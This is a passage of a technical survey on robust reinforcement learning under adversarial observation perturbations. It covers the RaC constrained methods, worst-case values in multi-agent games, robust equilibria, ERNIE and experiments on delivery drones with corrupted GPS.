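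When λ is fixed, the term −λd is the same for every policy, so dropping it leaves J + λJ_wc, the objective with a fixed weight w = λ. Andam and colleagues point out that in regularised training generally, a fixed weight is a multiplier that training never adjusts. In the cliff example, fixing the weight at 1/3 gives the same policy as requiring a worst-case return of at least 0, but the designer would have to solve the problem to know that the two match.

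An adjustable multiplier can find the weight during training. After each policy update, the algorithm sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \nu\,(J_{\text{wc}} - d)\big)$$

where ν is a learning rate. Suppose d = 0, ν = 0.05 and λ = 1/8. The robot drives 1.33 metres from the edge and its worst-case return is −3.33, so the new multiplier is 0.125 + 0.05 × 3.33 ≈ 0.292. The best distance for this multiplier is 1.90 metres, where the worst-case return is −0.32. The next update raises λ to about 0.308, and further updates bring it towards 1/3. If λ had started at 0.8, the robot would have had 1.33 to spare and the multiplier would have fallen to 0.733.

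The multiplier does not always settle. In the two-path example, suppose again that d = 0, with ν = 0.001 and λ starting at 0. The agent takes the narrow path, and its worst-case value of −90 raises λ to 0.09. It then switches to the wide path, where its worst-case value is 3.5 above d, so λ falls by 0.0035 per update. After 23 updates λ is below 0.011 and the agent returns to the narrow path. The cycle then repeats, so the policy the designer gets depends on when training stops.

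### Three constrained methods

The worst-case return is unknown during training, so Andam and colleagues replace it with the bounds from their analysis of the robustness gap. They call the resulting family RaC, for "robustness as a constraint".

**RaC-Mono** requires that the worst-case return not fall between updates, so the minimum d is the old policy's worst-case return. It enforces this by requiring the researchers' lower bound on the change in worst-case return to be at least zero.

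**RaC-SA** and **RaC-Radial** instead limit the robustness gap to a fraction η of natural return:

$$J(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where π_k is the old policy. With η = 0.2, an attacker should be able to remove at most 20 per cent. RaC-SA estimates the gap with the action-stability bound, and RaC-Radial with the bound that contains RADIAL's objective. In both, the multiplier rises when the estimate exceeds the tolerance and falls when it is below.

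A limit on the gap is different from a required minimum, because a policy can reduce the gap by earning less. Write Δ for the largest gap allowed. With the exact gap, the objective becomes

$$J - \lambda\,(J - J_{\text{wc}} - \Delta) = (1-\lambda)\,J + \lambda J_{\text{wc}} + \lambda\Delta$$

When λ is below 1, this is a weighted average of the two returns plus a term that does not depend on the new policy. When λ is above 1, lowering the natural return improves the objective. On the cliff, limiting the gap to at most 2 would push the robot 8 metres from the edge, where its natural return is 2 and its worst-case return is 0. Both are lower than at 4 metres, where the returns are 6 and 2. Andam and colleagues capped the multiplier at values between 0.05 and 1, but because they rescaled the gradients, these values do not correspond exactly to the λ in this formula.

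### What the constrained methods achieved

The table compares each constrained method with its closest unconstrained relative, under the attacks of the 2026 re-test. Natural returns are in brackets.

| Lowest attacked return (natural return) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-stability penalty alone | 3795.7 (4903) | 1128.5 (3555) | 400.9 (6129) |
| RaC-SA | 4801.8 (4983) | 1073.8 (2276) | 3865.9 (5763) |
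| RADIAL and penalty | 4613.6 (5272) | 1053.6 (2877) | 3977.2 (4588) |
| RaC-Radial | 3727.8 (5903) | 1487.1 (2617) | 4644.0 (5585) |
| Worst-case term and penalty | 4396.7 (4786) | 1150.7 (3147) | 4444.1 (4800) |
| RaC-Mono | 4670.1 (5335) | 1156.8 (2782) | 1603.3 (4434) |

RaC-SA gained the most. On Walker2d, its natural return fell by 6 per cent and its lowest return under attack rose almost tenfold. But on Hopper, its natural return fell by more than a third, and it still scored slightly lower under attack than the simple penalty.

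On Hopper and Walker2d, RaC-Radial's lowest return under attack was higher than any other method's. On HalfCheetah, its lowest return was below those of both RADIAL with the penalty and RADIAL alone, which scored 4028.1. The SA-RL attack caused this low score, since RaC-Radial's return was at least 4510 under the other two attacks.

RaC-Mono beat the fixed-weight combination on HalfCheetah, matched it on Hopper and scored 64 per cent lower on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues suggest that steady improvement alone may be too weak a constraint. A policy with a very poor worst-case return can satisfy it by not getting worse. The multiplier can then fall towards zero, and training concentrates on natural return.

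The constraints make training runs longer. RaC-SA takes 19 minutes longer than the penalty alone, RaC-Radial takes 29 minutes longer than RADIAL with the penalty, and RaC-Mono takes 27 minutes longer than the worst-case term with the penalty.

#### The tolerance as a new setting

A learned multiplier spares the designer the choice of a weight, but RaC-SA and RaC-Radial need a tolerance instead. Andam and colleagues tried three, and measured the return under RS:

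| Method and task | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4476 | 4435 | 4802 |
| RaC-SA, Hopper | 1057 | 1226 | 610 |
| RaC-SA, Walker2d | 4858 | 4564 | 1679 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 888 | 4680 | 3769 |
| RaC-Radial, Hopper | 1396 | 1526 | 1151 |
| RaC-Radial, Walker2d | 4849 | 4783 | 3599 |

A tolerance of 20 per cent gave the most consistent results. A stricter one could do much worse, as with RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah. On the same task, RaC-SA did best with the loosest tolerance. If the tolerance worked as intended, allowing a larger loss should not have made the policy more robust, so other factors, such as the random seed or the difficulty of the optimisation, must also affect the results.

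The main results are for the tolerance that did best on each task. For RaC-SA this was 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, 20 per cent on Hopper and 10 per cent on Walker2d. The researchers also searched over the multiplier's learning rate and cap, so the constrained methods still needed tuning. A designer who picked one tolerance in advance could get lower scores.

### Why the constraint can be broken

The constraint omits the bounds' terms for the distance between the new and old policies and relies on PPO's clipping instead. Andam and colleagues argue that using both would make updates too cautious, and accept that the constraint may fail without the terms.

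They also prove how large the failure can be in one update, if the new policy satisfies the shortened constraint. For RaC-SA, the gap can exceed the tolerance by

$$2\alpha\,\bar{D}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k)$$

where D̄ is the average total variation distance between the policies, and α is the constant from the action-stability bound. With the earlier value of 20,000 for α, even a distance of 0.01 allows an excess of 400, twice the largest possible gap. RaC-Radial has a similar allowance, with a different constant. RaC-Mono's worst-case return can fall by a corresponding amount at every update, and many small falls could add up.

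The implementation also estimates the largest reward and advantage from the current batch. If a rare accident would reduce reward far more than anything in the batch, the estimated bound is too low.

The cap on the multiplier is another reason for failure, and it may matter more. Suppose natural return is 80 and the tolerance is 20 per cent, so the gap may be at most 16. If the average distance between the policy's actions on true and false observations is 0.01, the action-stability bound on the gap is 200, which is 184 too high. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the multiplier rises by 0.0184 per update and goes from 0.05 to a cap of 0.1 in three updates. It stays there unless the average distance falls below 16/20,000 = 0.0008. Until it does, training is back to using a fixed weight, equal to the cap, and the constraint remains unsatisfied.

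The published training curves show returns and not multipliers, so it is unclear how often this happened. The attack results suggest that the tolerances were seldom met:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA, tolerance | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| RaC-SA, loss under the worst attack | 4% | 53% | 33% |
| RaC-Radial, tolerance | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| RaC-Radial, loss under the worst attack | 37% | 43% | 17% |

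In five of the six cases, the attackers removed more reward than the tolerance allowed. The comparison is not exact, because the constraint applies to discounted returns and the tests measure interquartile means over whole episodes. But a tolerance of 10 per cent does not guarantee that the policy will keep 90 per cent of its reward. The constrained methods are still useful because several of them found better policies.

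### A milder constraint on bad runs

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022) proposed CPPO, an earlier variant of PPO, partly because training for the worst case can make policies too pessimistic. Without working out what the strongest attacker could do, CPPO maximises average return while keeping conditional value at risk, a measure of how bad the policy's worst runs are, within a limit.

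Suppose the policy's own random choices make it swerve in one training run out of 200. The average return is 8.51 on the narrow path and 7.98 on the wide one, so ordinary PPO still pushes the policy toward the narrow path. In the worst tenth of runs, one in 20 contains a swerve, and their average return is 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 9 = 4.05 on the narrow path and 7.78 on the wide one. Requiring this worst-tenth average to be at least 6 would rule out the narrow path.

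This constraint depends only on accidents that occur in training. If the policy learns to keep straight in every run with correct observations, the constraint no longer rules out the narrow path, even though an attacker could still make the agent swerve there.

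## What the worst case means when several agents act

On the narrow path, an agent that swerves loses only its own reward. When several agents share an environment, one agent's error can lower the reward of all of them.

In a team of n agents, each agent i has its own policy πⁱ and its own observation. An attacker hⁱ may replace the true state s in that observation by any state in a permitted set Bⁱ(s). The environment computes the reward and the next state from the true state and all the agents' actions together. If the agents share one reward, the team's worst-case value is

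$$V^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s) = \min_{h^1,\dots,h^n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R\big(s_t,\ \pi^1(h^1(s_t)),\dots,\pi^n(h^n(s_t))\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]$$

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, call this setting a state-adversarial Markov game. They prove that a strongest attack exists against any team with fixed policies. Their proof merges all the attackers into one, which chooses a list of observations, one for each agent. Attacking the team is then an ordinary decision process, as it is with one agent, but with many more choices. If four agents have five allowed observations each, the merged attacker has 5⁴ = 625 possible lists in every state.

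Choosing good policies for the team is harder, because the best policy for one agent depends on how its teammates respond to false observations.

### Two robots and one signal

Two robots see a signal that points left or right with equal probability, and each then chooses a lane. Their reward is 10 if both take the signalled lane, 4 if both take the other lane, and −10 if they take different lanes. Each robot acts only on its own reading of the signal, and the attacker can reverse either reading or both.

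| Policies | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the signal | 10 | −10 |
| One follows the signal, the other always goes left | 0 | −10 |
| Both always go left | 7 | 7 |

If both robots follow the signal, the attacker can separate them by reversing one reading. Suppose one robot switches to always going left. False readings no longer affect it, but its partner still follows the signal, so the robots take different lanes whenever the signal points right, even without an attack. When the signal points left, the attacker can separate them by reversing the partner's reading. The natural return falls to 0 and the worst-case return stays at −10.

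If both agents always go left, they earn 10 for one signal and 4 for the other, whether or not they misread the signal. Always going left is therefore safe only if the partner does the same.

Let w be the probability that the strongest attacker is present. If both robots follow the signal, they earn 10 − 20w on average. If only one robot switches to always going left, they earn −10w on average, which is less for every w below 1. If both switch, they earn 7, which is more than following the signal earns when w exceeds 0.15.

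A robot can raise the worst-case return to −3 by itself if it picks a lane at random, because the attacker can then no longer be sure of separating the robots. But the natural return drops to 0, so this is worthwhile only if w is above about 0.59. For w between 0.15 and 0.59, the robots would gain by switching to the left lane together, but neither can gain by changing alone.

Small changes by both robots at once do not help either, unless w exceeds about 0.54. Gradient training that starts with both robots following the signal can therefore remain at that policy, much as ARPO remains at the coasting policy on the hill.

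### Errors that arrive together

Teams can also have correlated errors, which a single agent's perturbation radius does not describe. Suppose there is no attacker, but each robot misreads the signal 10 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the robots take different lanes 18 per cent of the time, and following the signal earns 6.34 on average. If both robots use the same faulty sensor, they misread the signal at the same times, so they always take the same lane and earn 9.4 on average.

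The worst-case value covers every combination of false observations, including the most harmful. This is too pessimistic for robots that share a sensor, because an attacker who must reverse both readings or neither can reduce the return only to 4, not −10.

In other tasks, shared errors are worse. Suppose either of two robots can stop a vehicle when it sees an obstacle, and each misses the obstacle 10 per cent of the time. Both miss it 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they share a sensor.

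Agents that pool their readings can avoid some of the damage. A central controller could send both robots to the signalled lane when their readings agree and to the left lane when they disagree. The robots would never separate, so the natural return would be 10 and the worst-case return 4. The agents in the game that Han and colleagues study can't do this because each acts only on its own observation.

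Errors can also spread over time, because an agent misled by a false observation changes the situation its teammates face at the next step. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two agents whose paths cross. One agent receives a false position for the other, takes a straight path that looks safe, and collides with the other agent. A robust path would avoid every position the other agent might actually occupy.

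### Robust equilibrium

He and colleagues look for policies that no agent has a reason to change. In their game, each agent has its own attacker, which receives the negative of that agent's reward. A robust equilibrium is a set of policies for all the agents and attackers in which, from every state, none of them can gain by changing its own policy while the rest stay the same. If ρ stands for the attackers' policies, a star marks the equilibrium policies, and −i means everyone except i, the condition is

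$$V^i_{\pi_*,\,(\rho^i,\rho^{-i}_*)}(s)\ \ge\ V^i_{\pi_*,\,\rho_*}(s)\ \ge\ V^i_{(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_*),\,\rho_*}(s)$$

The left inequality means that attacker i cannot lower agent i's value by changing alone, and the right one means that agent i cannot raise it.

He et al. chose an equilibrium as the goal, rather than the highest worst-case return, because agents may have different rewards. Two competing agents, for example, have no common return to maximise. The choice is less obvious when the agents share a reward.

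In the two-robot game, always going left is a robust equilibrium. A robot that went right while its partner went left would get −10 whatever the signal. But there are other robust equilibria, and their returns can be far above the worst case. Suppose both robots follow the signal, and each attacker independently reverses its robot's reading with probability 10/17, or about 0.59. A robot then expects −1.76 from either lane:

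$$\tfrac{7}{17}\times 10 - \tfrac{10}{17}\times 10 \approx -1.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{10}{17}\times 4 - \tfrac{7}{17}\times 10 \approx -1.76$$

The first calculation is for the signalled lane and the second for the other. No robot can gain by changing alone, and the same calculations show that no attacker can either. Yet the attackers could reduce the return to −10 by agreeing that one always reverses the reading and the other never does. The equilibrium condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes by one attacker at a time. A designer who wants to know how much the team could lose still has to calculate the worst-case value.

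### The algorithms of He and colleagues

He and colleagues state that a robust equilibrium exists under five assumptions:

- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time.
- All agents share one reward.
- In any given true state, the attacker's possible actions correspond one to one with the possible false observations.

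The first algorithm, robust multi-agent Q-learning (RMAQ), stores a value for every combination of state, agents' actions and attackers' actions. At each step it uses the current values as the payoffs of a one-stage game between agents and attackers, and finds an equilibrium of that game. It then moves the stored value for the latest step towards the reward plus γ times the next state's value under the equilibrium.

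He and colleagues prove that the values converge if training visits every combination of state and actions infinitely often, the learning rate meets standard conditions and each one-stage game has an equilibrium. But the tables that store these values grow quickly. With ten states, four agents, four attackers and five actions for each agent and attacker, they have 4 × 10 × 5⁴ × 5⁴ entries, or about 15.6 million. Even finding an equilibrium of a one-stage game can be hard.

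RMAQ was tested on a game with two players and two states. In one state the players earn 1 if they choose the same action, and in the other they earn 1 if they choose different actions. The state changes only after they earn a reward. With correct observations and a discount factor of 0.99, the best policies earn 100. Two attackers can each show a player the wrong state.

If both players act at random, they earn 50, and false observations cannot lower this. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, because a partner acting at random will match it half the time regardless. RMAQ's values settled after about 7,000 steps, when the players' discounted reward was 49.99. When He and colleagues made attacks more frequent, the reward from random play stayed steady while the reward from the best ordinary policies kept falling.

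For larger problems, neural networks replace the tables. The resulting algorithm, RMAAC (robust multi-agent actor-critic), trains a policy, an attacker and a critic for each agent. Each critic scores the true state together with the actions of all agents and attackers.

The tests compared RMAAC with MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents using critics that have full information, and with M3DDPG, a version of MADDPG that trains each agent to handle hostile behaviour by the others. They covered five small simulated games and two types of perturbation, using attackers that came from RMAAC's own training. RMAAC had the highest average reward in nine of the ten combinations. With correct observations, it beat both other methods in only one of the five games, so it also gives up ordinary reward.

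Memory also helped in all five games: policies that used the four latest observations did better than policies that used only the current one. In physical deception, for example, where two agents must keep an opponent from learning which landmark is the target, the reward rose from 5.71 to 7.72.

### Why an equilibrium may not exist

All six researchers on that paper also worked on Han and colleagues' study, which instead concludes that a robust equilibrium does not always exist, even with finitely many states and actions.

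A version of the signal game with one robot shows why. The robot earns 10 in the signalled lane and 4 in the other, and the attacker can reverse its reading of the signal. In a robust equilibrium, the robot must earn 10 for both signals. If it earned less when the signal pointed left, for instance, it could earn more in that state by always going left.

To earn 10 both times, the robot must use the attacker's reports to tell the signals apart. But then the attacker can swap its reports and reduce the return to 4, so no pair of policies can satisfy the condition for both signals. Adding a second robot whose actions don't affect the reward makes this a two-agent game, which also has no equilibrium.

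Two robots that must use the same lane have an equilibrium, because a robot that changes lanes alone gets a reward of −10. This penalty keeps both robots in the left lane even when the signal points right.

In their proof, Han and colleagues use a variant of RMAQ's test game in which the agents stay in a state for as long as they keep earning reward. They argue that an equilibrium would require the agents to always match in the first state and never match in the second. They overlook random play, which is a robust equilibrium here for the same reason as in RMAQ's test game. Their theorem is still correct, because the one-robot game has no robust equilibrium.

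### How the two results fit together

The one-robot game also meets all five of He and colleagues' assumptions. The attacker can leave the reading alone or reverse it, and these two actions produce different observations in each state. The five assumptions therefore cannot guarantee an equilibrium, contrary to He and colleagues' theorem.

The gap in the proof comes from solving a separate game for each true state. The solution is to go left on every reading when the signal points left, and right on every reading when it points right. The robot would have to know the true signal to choose between these solutions, but it sees only the attacker's report. He et al. extend the theorem to policies with memory by the same method, so that version has the same gap.

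Han and colleagues describe He and colleagues' condition as a one-to-one mapping for the attacker's policy. This is stronger than the printed condition, and it can reconcile the two results if the mapping is also fixed. For example, if the attacker always reverses the signal, the robot can learn that "left" means right and earn 10 every time. Han and colleagues prove that the game remains an ordinary Markov game under any fixed one-to-one renaming of the states, and finite Markov games have equilibria.

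The printed assumption also allows an attacker to report "left" for both signals, which a renaming cannot do. The reading then carries no information. A robust equilibrium can still exist in such a game, as in RMAQ's test, but a designer has to check each case.

### The best worst-case average

Han and colleagues propose a goal that does not depend on an equilibrium. They average the team's worst-case value over the possible starting states and look for the policies that make this average highest:

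$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{s}\Pr(s_0=s)\,V^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s)$$

They call a policy that maximises this average a robust agent policy, and prove that one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The average changes continuously with the agents' action probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded, so some policy reaches the maximum.

In the two-robot game, always going left achieves the highest possible worst-case average, 7. No other policies can do better, because the attacker can report "left" to both robots every time. The robots then behave the same way for both signals, and the most they can earn on average is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Always going right gives the same average. If the signal pointed left 70 per cent of the time, always going left would be better, earning an average of 8.2 compared with 5.8 for always going right.

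This goal fits the worst-case training used for single agents, but it requires the agents to share a reward. Even when a best policy provably exists, training may not find it, as with the robots that keep following the signal.

Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C (robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic), uses a critic that takes the true state and all the agents' actions as input. Each agent has a policy network and, as in SA-RL, a learned attacker. Training adjusts the policies to raise the critic's prediction and the attackers to lower it. After training, each agent needs only its own policy and observation.

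The experiments compared RMA3C with MADDPG, M3DDPG and MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, on four small games with a perturbation radius of 1. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In exchange target, each of two agents knows only the other's destination. In keep-away, an opponent tries to block one agent from its target. The table gives the average episode reward under trained attackers.

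| Method | Cooperative navigation | Exchange target | Keep-away | Physical deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −537.6 | −71.7 | −14.7 | −0.95 |
| M3DDPG | −515.9 | −70.7 | −13.5 | −0.70 |
| MAPPO | −572.4 | −109.3 | not tested | not tested |
| RMA3C | −400.8 | −50.2 | −9.6 | 1.23 |

RMA3C did best on all four. In cooperative navigation, its reward under attack was close to the −388.6 that MADDPG earned with correct observations. However, the attackers came from RMA3C's own training, and new ones trained against each finished team might do more damage. Keep-away and physical deception include opponents with conflicting goals, so the theory for shared rewards does not cover them.

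### Misbehaving teammates and uncertain dynamics

An agent with a false observation still follows its policy, so it can take only its reachable actions. A teammate that has broken down, or that someone else controls, can take any action. If both robots' policies always go left, no false observation can make them go different ways, but a faulty robot could still go right, which gives a return of −10.

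Some methods address this problem directly. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) adds a training term that discourages agents from over-reacting to one another, so it needs no attacker during training. It outperformed the best alternative by 14.29 per cent in a test with real robots. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which agents are unsure whether their teammates are reliable ("Byzantine" is a computing term for components that may fail in arbitrary ways).

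*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies robust Markov games, which extend robust Markov decision processes to several agents. The dynamics are uncertain, but the agents see the true state and can respond differently in each one. Han and colleagues point out that equilibria for the individual states can then combine into an equilibrium for the whole game. False observations prevent this when they make an agent use the response meant for one state in a different state.

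## Training several agents to act on noisy observations

A team of agents can use more information during training than its members will have afterwards. A simulator can give a critic the true state and every agent's action, while each policy learns to act on its own agent's observation. After training, the designer discards the critic and each agent acts alone. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

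MADDPG works this way. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, write the target for its critic as

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \mu^1(o^1),\dots,\mu^n(o^n)\big)$$

where s′ is the next true state, oⁱ is what agent i observes there and μⁱ is its policy. The alternative is independent learning, in which each agent's critic sees only what that agent sees.

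### Where a worst-case term can go

A designer could attach a worst-case term to a shared critic, to a separate critic for each agent, or to each agent's policy.

With a shared critic, the target would use the worst combination of reachable actions. If 𝒜ⁱ is the set of actions that some allowed observation could make agent i take in s′, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a^1\in\mathcal{A}^1,\dots,\,a^n\in\mathcal{A}^n} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', a^1,\dots,a^n)$$

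This is WocaR's target with one action per agent. It accounts for mistakes that do harm only when several agents make them together, but the number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents.

With separate critics, each agent could search only its own reachable actions and assume that its teammates read their observations correctly. This search is much smaller but can miss the worst attack. In the earlier example, two robots can each stop a vehicle before it hits an obstacle. Stopping is worth 10 and a collision is worth −100. An attacker who hides the obstacle from both robots causes the collision, so the worst-case value is −100. Each robot's critic still predicts 10, because its prediction is based on the other robot seeing the obstacle and stopping the vehicle.

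A term on each agent's policy, such as the action-stability penalty, needs no estimate of reward, but this also means it cannot distinguish dangerous combinations of mistakes from harmless ones. In the two-robot signal game, robots that always took opposite lanes would have a penalty of zero and a return of −10.

### ERNIE's penalty on each policy

Bukharin and colleagues put the term on the policies. Their method, ERNIE, starts from a result about smoothness. Take the change in each action's probability, ignore its sign and add up the changes. A policy is L-smooth if this total is at most L times the change in the observation. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value and every false observation is within ε of the truth, then

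$$|V - V_{\text{attacked}}| \le \frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if the environment changes abruptly from one state to the next. It restates the earlier action-stability bound, since an L-smooth policy has a total variation distance of at most Lε/2. An exact sum of the two parts of the proof gives half the printed bound, which matches the earlier one.

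Bukharin and colleagues apply the result to teams by treating the agents as one large agent. They say it carries over unchanged, but the smoothness of the combined policy depends on the number of agents. If four agents act independently and each one's probabilities can change by Lε, the probabilities of their joint actions can change by up to 4Lε. With γ = 0.99, the printed bound is then 80,000Lε. No loss can exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if Lε is below 0.0025.

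A second theorem shows that a smooth policy can earn close to the best possible reward if rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state. The optimal action values Q then change gradually too, and so does a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ηQ). A larger η makes the policy favour the best action more strongly but also makes it more sensitive to the state. For any accuracy c, some policy loses at most 2c/(1 − γ) compared with the best one and has a smoothness constant proportional to 1/c, so halving the permitted loss doubles the sensitivity that the theorem allows.

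ERNIE applies essentially the same penalty as SA-PPO to each agent's policy. For deterministic policies, it replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the distance between the actions chosen on the true and false observations. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the sum of the agents' penalties.

ERNIE therefore regularises actions and does not estimate worst-case values. It also gives every state the same weight, λ. Bukharin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on the state in future work, and WocaR already weights states by importance for a single agent.

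ERNIE-A, a variant meant for teammates that misbehave, does involve the critic. It penalises the largest change in the team's action value when a few agents change their actions. The penalty pulls the values of different joint actions together, but it does not find the lowest value. If one wrong action turns a return of 10 into −10, a critic that gives similar values to the joint actions with and without that mistake is wrong.

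### Letting the policy anticipate the attack

When several agents learn at once, each one's experience keeps changing because its teammates are changing too. Bukharin and colleagues found that the penalty could make training quite unstable, and they suspected it amplified this effect. They based their remedy on the Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader, and the follower is a search that takes K gradient steps towards the observation that changes the policy's output most.

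Ordinary training treats the perturbation as fixed when it computes the penalty's gradient. ERNIE also accounts for how changing the weights would change the perturbation that the search finds.

Suppose a policy's action is θ times its observation, and the penalty is the squared change in the action when the observation changes by δ, which is θ²δ². The search for the worst perturbation starts at δ = 0.1 and takes one gradient step with step size 0.5. With θ = 1, this step doubles the perturbation to 0.2, and the penalty is 0.04. If we hold the perturbation at 0.2, the gradient with respect to θ is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. But a smaller θ would also have made the search step smaller, and including this effect doubles the gradient to 0.16.

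The extra term disappears in this example if the search stops at the edge of the permitted range. With a radius of 0.15, the perturbation would stay at 0.15 after a small change in θ, so the ordinary gradient would be complete. The printed search formula doesn't keep the perturbation within its radius, so the size of the benefit depends on how the program enforces the limit.

ERNIE's extra computation is moderate. On cooperative navigation with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with MADDPG, 1.83 with ERNIE and 3.25 with M3DDPG.

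### What ERNIE's tests found

The main tests used four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions. Each light chose an action every second, and longer queues, longer waits and more emergency stops lowered its reward. The table shows average rewards for ERNIE added to COMA, a multi-agent policy-gradient method with a shared critic. Less negative rewards are better.

| Method | Training conditions | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
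|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 | −108.5 |
| ERNIE without the Stackelberg form | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 | −91.7 |
| ERNIE | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 | −91.7 |

ERNIE had a higher reward than COMA in every column, including the one without disturbance, so part of its advantage under noise comes from having learned the task better. Noise of 0.1 lowered COMA's reward by 14.1 points and ERNIE's by 8.0. At the higher noise level, ERNIE lost more than COMA, 24.1 points against 19.3. The Stackelberg form helped under training conditions but made little difference in the other columns.

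Bukharin and colleagues also copied the four trained lights to fill larger grids.

| Method | Four-by-four grid | Six-by-six grid |
|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | −401.6 | −320.7 |
| QCOMBO with ERNIE | −217.2 | −152.6 |
| COMA | −384.2 | −330.6 |
| COMA with ERNIE | −394.1 | −337.3 |

ERNIE greatly improved QCOMBO, which learns action values for each light and for the whole team. But ERNIE did slightly worse than plain COMA on both grids, although the accompanying text says it outperformed the baselines. Without the Stackelberg form, ERNIE did slightly better than plain COMA, scoring −369.4 and −319.2 on the two grids.

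In four small simulated games, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level. It also improved MAPPO in a test where two drones had to follow a leader with Gaussian noise in their observations. None of these experiments included attackers trained against the finished policies, so the teams' worst-case returns could be much lower than those measured.

### Drones that share false positions

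Zongo and colleagues used an action-stability penalty in a task where one faulty sensor can mislead several agents. Small delivery drones fly two fixed routes, each about 10 km long, which cross at one point and merge at another. Every second, each drone speeds up or slows down by 2.57 m/s, or keeps its speed. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position, and its policy receives data on itself and up to five neighbours within 500 m. Bad GPS signals can therefore corrupt everything a drone observes.

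A drone loses up to 0.08 points per step for each neighbour between 100 and 500 m away, and about 1.1 for each neighbour within 100 m, which counts as a near-collision. Changing speed also has a small penalty.

All the drones run the same policy, which PPO trains on their pooled experience. The critic shares most of its network with the policy and receives the same local observation, so training is centralised only in that it pools the drones' experience to update one network.

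Each observation is false with probability R. A false observation Ξ comes from a box around the true state S. Positions may be wrong by up to 60 m in each horizontal direction, speeds by up to 2 m/s and headings by up to 5 degrees. The combined position error can therefore reach about 85 m, which is close to the 100 m that defines a near-collision.

The false observations come from the earlier first-order formula and its frozen critic. Zongo and colleagues also freeze the policy trained with that critic, and train a new copy of the network with values of R between 0 and 0.5.

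Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, reports early experiments in which the network that generated the attacks changed along with the policy instead of being frozen. Within a few iterations, the policy became almost deterministic and stopped exploring.

Zongo and colleagues add an action-stability penalty and an anchor penalty to PPO's loss, each with a weight of 0.01:

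$$P_{\text{stable}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \Xi)\big), \qquad P_{\text{anchor}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\big)$$

The anchor penalty keeps the new policy close to π₀, the frozen original policy, when observations are correct. The method uses the observation with the lowest estimated critic value, which may not change the action at all, whereas SA-PPO looks for the observation that changes the action most.

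### Near-collisions in the simulator

Over 100 simulated episodes, both policies were about equally safe on correct observations. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions up to a corruption rate R of about 0.25, and the robust one up to about 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust one about 5, even though the robust policy had never trained above R = 0.5.

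However, the attack may have been weaker against the robust policy. Zongo and colleagues write that the frozen critic generates the adversary throughout. If that includes the tests, the attack exploited weaknesses in the ordinary policy's critic, and no attacker searched for the robust policy's weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* shows that settings that produce the strongest attackers against one trained agent are often ineffective against another.

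#### Why the stability penalty failed alone

Both penalties were necessary. With only the anchor, the drones flew safely at low corruption rates but became much less safe above R ≈ 0.5. With only the stability penalty, they had many near-collisions even when R was zero. Zongo and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistent outputs without a stable reference makes the learned representation collapse.

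A policy can reduce the stability penalty to zero by ignoring its observations. PPO's usual bonus for random actions may also have encouraged the drones to ignore their observations, because a policy that chooses all three speed changes with equal probability gets the largest bonus and no stability penalty.

Ahmed avoids part of this problem by treating the action probabilities on the correct observation as fixed when computing the penalty's gradient. Training then moves the response to the false observation towards the normal response, but not the other way round. Zongo and colleagues don't describe such a step. Testing this step without the anchor would show whether it is enough to prevent the collapse.

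#### Limits of the experiment

Zongo and colleagues point out that their false observations are independent from step to step. At R = 0.35, the chance that the next five observations are all false is about 0.5 per cent. By contrast, a real attacker can take over a GPS receiver and move the reported position away slowly and consistently. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

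The algorithm also corrupts each drone's observation separately, so two drones may receive different false positions for the same neighbour, whereas a single false broadcast would give both the same one. The simulations leave out communication delays and lost messages.

The only comparison is with ordinary PPO, so the results show that this training helps, but not that the first-order attack works better than an iterative search or adding noise to the observations.

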